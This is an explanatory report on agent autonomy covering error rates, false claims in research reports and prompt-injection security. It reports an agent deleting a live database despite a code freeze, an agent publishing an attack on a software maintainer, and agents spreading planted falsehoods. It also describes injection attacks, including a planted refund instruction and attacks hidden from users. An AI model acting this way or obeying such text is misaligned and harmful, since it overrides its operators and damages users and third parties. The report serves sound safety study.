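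Horizons on real work may be much shorter than any of these. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, using figures the companies had published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam is a commentator, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The comparison with METR's benchmark is loose, because a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the people METR hired to time it. But he finds that horizons projected from the benchmark are more than thirty times longer than these, a larger gap than that difference in expertise would explain.

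### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Another explanation for the short 80% horizons is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, tested this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive:

chance of success on a task of length *t* = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*)

Here *λ* sets the time scale and *κ* sets how the failure rate changes over time. If *κ* is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The rate falls if *κ* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton estimated *κ* to be below 1 for every model he tested, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for the people who had attempted the same tasks. He suggested that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while AI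 models keep making errors throughout.

This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate after all. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose estimated *κ* was similar to that of other models. With a typical *κ* of 0.6, the Weibull curve predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is closer to METR's 27 minutes than the original prediction of 93 was, but it is still too high.

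However, neither Hamilton's result nor the short 80% horizons can show that the failure rate falls within a task, because METR's data compare different tasks of different lengths, never the same task at several lengths. As the example with two half-lives showed, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling rate overall even if the rate doesn't fall within any single task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that whenever METR's standard curve gives an 80% horizon no more than a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, every task could have a constant failure rate, with the rate differing between tasks. Both Opus models in the table meet this condition. The same curves are also compatible with failure rates that rise within each task.

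Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant, rises or falls as the task goes on. If the rate is constant for a given kind of task, the agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a two-hour task of that kind once. If it completes the pair of one-hour tasks more often, the rate must be rising. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records of individual runs and found no model for which the data clearly indicated a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the comparison suggested that the rate does not simply fall or stay constant.

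That finding is fragile. In METR's newer data, the main analysis gave the same result for nine of the ten strongest models, but an analysis limited to tasks that people had completed under timed conditions gave it for none. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every task length, which the data can't confirm. The paper is a preprint by one author, who says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and reports checking the proofs personally. The negative part of the argument is better supported because it follows from established results in survival analysis and doesn't depend on METR's data.

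Deciding how long to leave an agent alone is hardest when the agent must be highly reliable. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the existing data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. A company whose agent makes payments would want at least 99% reliability, but it can't determine from the available data whether the agent achieves that on hour-long tasks or only three-minute ones.

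### When errors depend on one another

The simple formula assumes that each step is independent. A real agent's steps are not, which can make long tasks either safer or more dangerous than the formula predicts.

The main reason for optimism is that agents can repair their own errors. A coding agent can run a test, see it fail and fix the fault, but the formula would treat that mistake as fatal. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found the later model much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating an action that had not worked. In the first table, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors completes a 500-step task 61% of the time, although it still makes five errors on average.

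But an agent can only repair the errors it detects. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback. In a more recent example from METR's November 2026 update, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. A failing test makes a programming error obvious, but nothing comparable happens when an agent chooses a poor research question. Self-repair is therefore likely to help least in work where people also find it hard to judge the result.

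Errors can also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on an artificial many-step task and reported that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. This is possibly because a language model continues the text it is given, and text that contains many mistakes is likely to be continued with more.

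When an agent's first mistake makes later ones more likely, the effect matters more for harm than for success rates. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error on each step until its first mistake, and a 5% chance on every step after that. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, because the higher rate begins only after the first error. But its average number of errors is about 2.5, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%. If a programmer removed the first error, and the record of it, as soon as it happened, she would also prevent the extra errors it would have led to. Correcting an error doesn't have this added benefit when errors are independent, so the effect strengthens the case for frequent checks.

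Several errors can also have a single cause. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one job out of ten and gets all 100 steps of that job wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. It gets 90% of its steps right. If its errors were independent, it would almost never complete a 100-step job correctly, but it completes 90% of them. Shared causes therefore make failures rarer than independent errors would, but each failure is much larger. They also affect when a check is most useful. In this example, checking the first step would reveal every failure, but the same check would miss an agent that starts well and loses track of an instruction halfway through a long task.

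The same reasoning applies to several agents working together, which Kim and colleagues study in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). If five agents work in sequence, each has a 90% chance of doing its part correctly, and none checks the part before, the chain succeeds only 59% of the time. If three agents instead attempt the same task independently, each with a 50% chance of success, and a reliable test picks out a correct answer, the group succeeds 87.5% of the time.

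That improvement shrinks when the agents tend to fail on the same tasks, as copies of one model do. For example, suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of its tasks and always fails on another third, like GPT-5 near its horizon. If three copies each have an even chance on the remaining third, at least one copy succeeds on only 62.5% of all tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across METR's data. According to Zhao's summary, repeated attempts by the same model at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Adding more copies of the same agent is therefore a weak substitute for a check by something that fails in different ways.

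### When an error takes effect

So far this section has treated all errors as equally serious, but an agent with more freedom may also choose how much to risk on each step. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) examined this freedom by varying whether a language model could set its own bets. The design is useful because it can change one aspect of autonomy while keeping the model and the game the same.

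However, larger bets alone can cause more bankruptcies in such an experiment. Suppose a player starts with $100 and has a 40% chance of doubling each bet, and otherwise loses it. A player who must bet $10 each time cannot go bankrupt within five rounds, while one who bets everything each time has a 99% chance of doing so. The difference comes entirely from the size of the bets. To show that freedom had made a model's judgement worse, an experimenter would also need to compare the model with a simple rule that bets similar amounts. This distinction may matter less when assessing harm, because the money is lost either way.

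Harm also depends on whether anyone can review a mistake before it takes effect. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the live database of a company whose founder was using the agent. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agent Incident Registry* that it did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and despite repeated instructions to make no changes. The agent then reported, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

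If the same model had only been able to suggest commands, it could have made the same mistake, but the founder would have seen the suggestion to delete the database and could have ignored it. Because the agent could run the command itself, the mistake caused damage immediately. The agent's admission was accurate but came too late to prevent the damage. It is also weak evidence of why the deletion happened, since a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour that doesn't reflect the actual cause.

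One command was enough to cause the deletion, so it is a poor example of small errors building up over hundreds of steps. Making each step more reliable would make such an event less likely, but an agent that takes thousands of steps will sometimes make even a very rare error. Approval prompts are most valuable for actions that are hard to reverse, such as a deletion without a separate backup, because it may be too late to fix the error afterwards.

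Wang and colleagues found the same contrast across 695 reported incidents involving AI agents. All 12 types of failure they identified occurred both when people took part in every step and when the agent took the lead. When agents had more autonomy, some incidents involved actions that nobody could undo, and some harmed people who had never used the agent. Public reports can't show how common such cases are, because mistakes that someone catches in time are seldom publicized.

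Errors in text can also cause harm. Kumar and colleagues' registry includes 36 records in which a person acted on what an AI system had produced, and 31 of them involved real harm. The category leaves out bad advice that people read and rejected, so that share is not a failure rate. But the records show that having a person decide whether to act on an output protects against a mistake only if that person recognises it.

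## Does autonomy spread more false information?

A person who reads a false statement before acting on it has a chance to doubt it, and autonomy can remove that chance. An agent may treat its own mistake as a fact and carry it into later steps, a finished report or a memory that other agents read. It may also publish a false or damaging claim that no person chose to publish. Someone who wants to deceive the public may use many agents to do work that once needed a large staff, though in that case a person still chooses the falsehood and autonomy mainly saves labour.

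Mitchell and colleagues claim that autonomy amplifies inaccuracy. The most direct evidence on this claim comes from "deep research" agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report with citations.

### Unsupported claims in agents' reports

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models write such reports and checked whether each cited link worked, led to a page on the right topic and supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Another language model judged relevance and support, after the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. It counted a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it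 uncertain, so some unsupported claims may be true.

Onweller and colleagues then took two of the models and changed only how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) each could make before delivering its report.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

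A higher limit lets the agent do more before a person sees the result, so this experiment raises autonomy while holding the model fixed. The higher limit also changes the task, because the agent has more material to combine and probably makes more complicated claims. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload for the drops. GPT-5.4's largest single drop came between two and ten calls, which fits that explanation better than errors building up slowly over a long run. If they are right, having a person approve each search would help little, because the errors arise when the agent combines its findings.

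*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests instead whether the cited pages exist. It counts a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no record of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links when it answered with a simple web search and 13.3% in its deep research mode. It also cited about seven times as many links in that mode, so the number of invented links per question rose from less than one to about 15. But OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5% of its links, a lower share than any of the OpenAI search models tested. Those models differed from the one behind the agent, so the OpenAI figures can't isolate the effect of the longer process, but they do show that a long unsupervised search doesn't always produce many invented sources.

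Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the step at which errors enter. They studied three open-source systems in which some agents search, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. They compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with error rates of about 1% to 15%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search at once made mistakes in 62% of its sentences, and the agent that wrote research notes did so in 71%.

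Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, the last agent in the chain. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. This is weak support for the idea of a cascade, in which early mistakes pass from agent to agent until they reach the reader. Part of the result comes from the scoring rule, though, which counts an error against the orchestrator when it uses another agent's uncited note. The sample was also small, at 20 research questions.

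Agents can also check sources, so working longer without a person can reduce errors. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether links work and let them correct their own answers over several rounds. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, so the benefit depends on the model's capability. Pages can also fail to support a model's claims even when the links work. In Onweller and colleagues' main test, 100.0% of GPT-5.4's links worked, after rounding, but the pages supported fewer than half of its claims.

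*MIRA* (2026), which describes another research agent, tested a broader check. An automatic "gate" compared each report with a list of requirements, including traceable evidence, and sent it back for revision if it fell short. With the same model, the number of reports that met every requirement rose from none to 25 out of 32, using about 20 extra model calls per question. But the gate scored reports on the same requirements it had given the agent, so the result shows that agents can respond to automatic criticism, but is weaker evidence that their claims became more accurate.

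### False claims that pass between agents

An error can spread further when agents read one another's work. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulated network in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They wrote 540 false claims, ranging from highly plausible to impossible, and told some agents to promote them. The other agents were not told to favor any claim. In each round, an agent searched a simulated web, read its neighbours' messages, stated whether it accepted the claim and updated its private memory. If it accepted the claim, it also published a supporting article that other agents could find.

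In the worst case, 96.0% of the agents with no such instruction accepted the false claims. Acceptance barely fell after the promoters stopped, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Corrections aimed at a specific claim worked better than general warnings given in advance. At best, acceptance fell from 84.4% to 27.8%.

However, these agents had little chance to discover the truth, because the simulated web contained only background pages and articles by agents that promoted or accepted the claim. A real agent could often find a reliable source that contradicts a false claim, though perhaps not if the claim is obscure or newly invented. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in which paid services filled the web with articles about a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

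In Yan, Yue and colleagues' *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of five agents had to work out where an object ended up after people moved it from place to place. Each agent knew only part of the story, but together they had enough information to find the answer. When all five were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When an agent that had seen the last move lied about it, the figure fell to 14.2%. Honest agents kept spreading the lie even after the liar left.

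The groups without a liar better show how agents handle their own mistakes. When these groups failed, they mostly ended without agreeing on an answer, whereas groups with a liar settled on the false location in roughly four runs out of ten. So the agents were easy to mislead but seldom reached a shared false belief on their own. The puzzle is artificial, and a group that can search the web or write to a permanent memory might behave differently.

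The way agents are connected can also amplify or suppress errors, according to evidence cited in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The paper recommends tracking where each belief came from. With such a record, an agent could tell five independent reports from one report that four other agents had repeated. This would make the group more reliable without adding a person to it.

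Neither experiment compared groups of agents with and without human supervision. Both used a planted falsehood, so they measure how well a false claim persists once it is circulating, not how often agents would introduce one themselves.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. Willison (2026) recorded at the time that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post, about 1,100 words long, contained obvious factual errors of the kind language models invent.

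The evidence that software wrote and posted the attack is fairly strong. Shambaugh found from public activity data that the agent's account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the post appeared eight hours into that stretch. But this doesn't show who decided to attack him, because the person running the agent could have sent it instructions at any time.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. They described the project as a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and they usually answered its questions with short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". They also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which included instructions not to "stand down" or let people bully it, but none to attack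 anyone.

Nobody has been able to verify this account, and the only independent record is the agent's public activity. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility in detail. His reasons for doubt include that the operator is anonymous and left the agent running for six days after the attack.

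If the operator's account is true, this is a clear example of an agent publishing a damaging claim that no person chose to publish. The operator could have stopped the post if the agent had been required to hold it until they had read it. But the agent also needed an account that could publish, and its combative instructions probably made an attack more likely. A single case can't show how much each factor contributed, or how often agents with similar freedom publish such claims.

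The technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site admitted that AI had generated them, and its reporter apologised. In contrast to the attack itself, this case involved a journalist using AI as a tool and a news organisation choosing to publish the result. Human control over publication still did not guarantee that anyone checked the quotations.

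It did make the mistake easier to correct. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and readers knew whom to hold responsible. Shambaugh argues that untraceable agents break this system of reputation and trust. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. This was his impression, not a survey, but it suggests that autonomy could increase harm even if agents made no more false claims than people do, because their claims might stay uncorrected for longer.

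### Campaigns run by many agents

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, makes the case for expecting large deceptive campaigns. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt to how people respond. The agents also need little human oversight and can operate across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they mostly repeated the same messages on a fixed schedule.

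Schroeder and colleagues expect such swarms to harm democracy chiefly by creating a false impression of agreement. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and the average of many judgements is reliable only if they are independent. One operator with thousands of convincing accounts could make a fringe view look popular in many communities at once, and test different messages to see which worked best. Swarms could also harass journalists or politicians until they withdrew from public life. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, with their severity depending partly on platform design and the quality of government.

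*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated part of this process. Its agents tried to promote a political candidate and spread a shared hashtag across a network with no human intervention. When the researchers varied how much the agents knew about one another, those with minimal information coordinated nearly as closely as those that discussed strategy together. This supports the claim that a campaign could need little management, but it gives no evidence that real people would believe the messages or that the accounts would survive a platform's efforts to remove them.

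The evidence that AI can persuade real people concerns its capability rather than its autonomy. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A campaign worker could read every one of the same persuasive messages and send them by hand. Autonomy would let the campaign hold far more conversations with the same staff, so persuasiveness and autonomy could multiply each other's effects, but measuring persuasion alone doesn't test this.

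Producing more falsehoods also doesn't mean that proportionally more people will see them. Suppose a campaign publishes 100 posts that reach 1,000 people each, for 100,000 views. It then uses agents to publish another 9,900 posts from unknown accounts, which reach only ten people each. The campaign has published 100 times as many posts but only about doubled its views. Demand may also limit the spread of falsehoods, if the people most willing to accept a false claim can already find plenty that suit them.

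Schroeder and colleagues describe a case that fits this objection. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a large influence operation on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues conclude instead that human operators were too slow and expensive to adapt, and that AI agents could find receptive communities and build a following in them. This prediction may be right, but it concerns distribution, and cheaper writing alone would not bring it about.

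The objection is weaker when the audience consists of machines. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of rarely visited websites, apparently to get false stories into the data that companies use to train language models. Human attention does not limit such a campaign, and Yu and colleagues' simulation suggests that agents may readily accept the planted articles they find. The invented wristband shows that this can already happen with material that people paid to have written, so the deceiver does not need to be an autonomous AI.

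### The comparison that would isolate autonomy

To test whether autonomy itself makes research reports less accurate, an experimenter would use the same model, questions, tools and limit on tool calls in every group. In one group, a person would review the agent's notes before the agent reused them. In a second, nobody would see the agent's work until the report was finished. A third group, with an automatic checker, would show whether human review adds anything beyond automated checking. The experimenter would count the false claims in each report as well as the unsupported ones. Because reports differ in length, both the number of false claims and their share of all claims would matter.

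Several studies come close to answering this question, but none directly measures whether autonomy leads to more false claims. *IDRBench* (2026) ran seven models both autonomously and with a chance to ask for clarification, and interaction improved every model's reports. But it scored how well the reports matched what the user wanted, and a report can do that and still contain false claims. *PaperClaw* (2026) compared a research paper produced autonomously with one produced under a person's guidance, and an automated judge gave both 7.0 overall. But the papers were on different topics, and the score was for general quality. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) tracked how users' background information shaped an agent's recommendations, but did not test whether the agent's claims were true.

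No published study appears to have made the full comparison. Onweller and colleagues' experiment comes closest on accuracy, but it varied how much the agent did and did not add a person partway through.

Unreviewed publishing would need a separate test. An experimenter could put copies of one agent on a private replica of a site like GitHub, reject their work, and compare copies that post freely with copies whose operators must read each draft. An equivalent test for influence campaigns would give two teams the same model, budget and number of staff, and let only one team's agents post without review. It would have to measure what a real audience came to believe, which is difficult to do without deceiving people.

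## How does autonomy change the security of AI systems?

Planted text can mislead an agent and also control what it does. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a customer of the online shop could add a line to a complaint telling any AI system that reads it to issue a refund. If the programmer's agent reads complaints and has access to the payment service, it might obey, and the customer would get the shop's money without needing a password.

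This weakness arises because a language model receives its instructions and the data it processes as the same kind of text, whereas a well-designed conventional program keeps them apart. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentDojo* that models lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions from outside sources, but the model still has to recognise them each time, and it sometimes fails.

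Researchers distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types instructions to the model, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in an email, file or web page that the agent reads while working. Indirect injection is the larger concern for autonomous agents because the user may never see the text that changed the agent's behaviour.

### Three conditions for data theft

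An agent that obeys an attacker can only do what its tools allow. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A single tool can provide all three. An email account, for instance, holds private messages, accepts text from strangers, and can send replies.

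Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised by a person or another reliable check rather than work autonomously. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attacks that delete files or make payments.

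| Willison's condition | Meta's property | Autonomy or access? |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Sensitive systems or private data | Access |
| Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs | Mostly access, but an agent that chooses its own sources may meet more hostile text |
| A way to send data out | Changing things or communicating externally | Access, but autonomy determines whether a person sees the action first |

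All three conditions are therefore mainly about access. Autonomy affects how often an agent encounters hostile text and whether anyone can stop what it does in response. Meta's rule allows an agent with only two of the properties to work without supervision, but requires supervision for an agent with all three, even on a short task.

Meta gives examples of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and knows its user's private details, so it must ask for confirmation before booking anything. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, but it runs in a sealed browser with none of the user's accounts logged in. A coding agent can change live company systems with few human interventions, as long as a filter admits only material from trusted authors. The research assistant and the coding agent keep nearly all of their autonomy but give up some access.

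The rule has limits, some of which Meta acknowledges. It does not address an agent's own mistakes, and a user may approve an action without reading the warning. An agent with no access to private data can still do harm if it reads hostile pages and posts publicly, because an attacker could make it publish a false accusation. The coding agent's filter would fail if someone took over a trusted author's account.

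### Why repeated exposure matters

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, just as an agent's chance of getting *n* steps right was *q*ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

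If *p* is 1%, the attacker has an 18% chance of success after 20 attempts and an 87% chance after 200.

Here *k* counts only the hostile texts an agent reads. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains an attack, and each attack works 1% of the time. An agent that reads 1,000 pages a day would be compromised about once every 1,000 days, but a company running 1,000 such agents should expect one successful attack a day. Reaching more agents takes no extra effort from the attacker. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, that one attack on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

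Autonomy increases *k* when it lets a company do more work. For a fixed amount of work, it may not change *k*, because 200 customer complaints contain the same attacks whether or not the programmer's agent pauses between them.

Real attempts are not independent, and published results often fall well below the formula's predictions. The next table applies the formula to the success rate of a single attempt against each model. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the others from Anthropic's system card. The tests differ, so only the last two rows can be compared.

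| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Success predicted by formula | Success reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

One reason for the gap is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed on half of an agent's tasks and succeed 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts on a randomly chosen task is only 49%. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 controlling a screen show an extreme version of this pattern. With extended thinking on and 200 attempts per scenario, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had succeeded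 independently at that rate, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have been broken, but every success came in the same one.

Attackers can learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, but repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attack. A low average success rate for attacks can mean that an agent is slightly vulnerable everywhere or badly vulnerable in one place. Someone deploying the agent needs to know which, because an attacker who finds the weak place can return to it.

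### What tests of agents have found

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early standard test. It gives an agent 97 realistic tasks involving email, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. A program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether money moved, because an injection might also fool a second language model acting as the judge. Attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for attacks.

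More capable models tended to be easier to attack on AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried to obey, which gave users some protection. Comparing a weak supervised agent with a strong unsupervised one could therefore make autonomy look more dangerous than it is.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, describes a version with over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. But fixed collections of attacks become easy for new models to resist, and real attackers can invent new ones, so public competitions pay people to look for weaknesses.

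*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that the testing company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. Every model failed at least once on every kind of violation tested. Indirect attacks, which reach an agent through material it reads during its work, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, which a user makes in conversation. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that indirect attacks are more dangerous.

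The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks, most of which had worked on some model in the competition, and ran them on 19 models. A single attack broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke nearly all of them for most models. Robustness had little consistent relationship with a model's size or capability.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that used only indirect attacks, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers kept finding attacks that worked.

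In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer. An agent sorting email, for instance, had to mark an important message as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. A user who reads only the final answer would see no sign of such an attack. Dziemian and colleagues add that activity logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Checking each consequential action before the agent takes it could in principle stop the attack.

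The success rates overstate the danger from a typical attacker. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attacks and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Results since then have improved sharply for some models. In Anthropic's July 2026 comparison, attackers broke Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The best rival model, Meta's Muse Spark, failed in 16.5% of cases. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the public versions of rival models may have had extra safeguards. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct injection. These percentages come from a different test and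 don't measure how the risk grows with repeated attempts.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports independent results that Gray Swan published in December 2026. When the attacker had 15 attempts, 2.3% of attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% succeeded. A company that moved from the weakest model to the strongest would therefore reduce this risk about fortyfold without changing how it supervised its agents.

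These tests measure how often an attack gets past the model, and in some cases past automatic safeguards. None of them compared the same agent with and without a person approving its actions, so they can't show how much autonomy adds to the risk.

### A leak from an assistant with little autonomy

In June 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. They showed that an attacker could send a crafted email that made Copilot leak private data, even if the user never clicked on the email. Kumar and colleagues, whose registry includes the flaw, explain that Copilot retrieved the malicious text only during a session that the user had started, although news reports often described the attack as needing no user interaction. They add that nobody documented harm to a customer.

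Copilot could leak data while answering a single request, without working alone for hours. It met all three of Willison's conditions because it could read private files, receive email from strangers, and send data out. An agent can therefore be vulnerable to data theft with very little autonomy.

The assistant had some autonomy, since no person approved the outgoing data. An approval prompt at that point might have stopped the leak. However, few people would accept a prompt every time an assistant loaded an image or a link, and many would approve the request without recognising what data it carried.

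Willison lists flaws similar to Copilot's in more than a dozen products between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. Most of the products were assistants that answered one request at a time. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leak, which left the assistants about as autonomous as before. The list doesn't measure how often such attacks happen, because security researchers found many of the flaws before criminals used them, and chat assistants were the most common products to study.

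### Autonomy in an attacker's hands

Attackers can hijack a user's agent through prompt injection, but they can also run their own agents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code to look for weaknesses, break into systems and sort through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

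Outside security researchers questioned this account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that other companies would need to find the same attackers in their own systems, so nobody could check the account independently. The attackers relied largely on freely available hacking tools, and automated attacks are much older than language models. Some critics noted that Anthropic had a commercial interest in portraying its model as powerful and in arguing that defenders need similar AI systems.

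The estimate of 80% to 90% is also hard to interpret. If an AI system scans thousands of addresses while a person makes one decision about which company to attack, the system has done nearly all the steps but not necessarily most of the important work. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. This unreliability was an obstacle to running the campaign without people.

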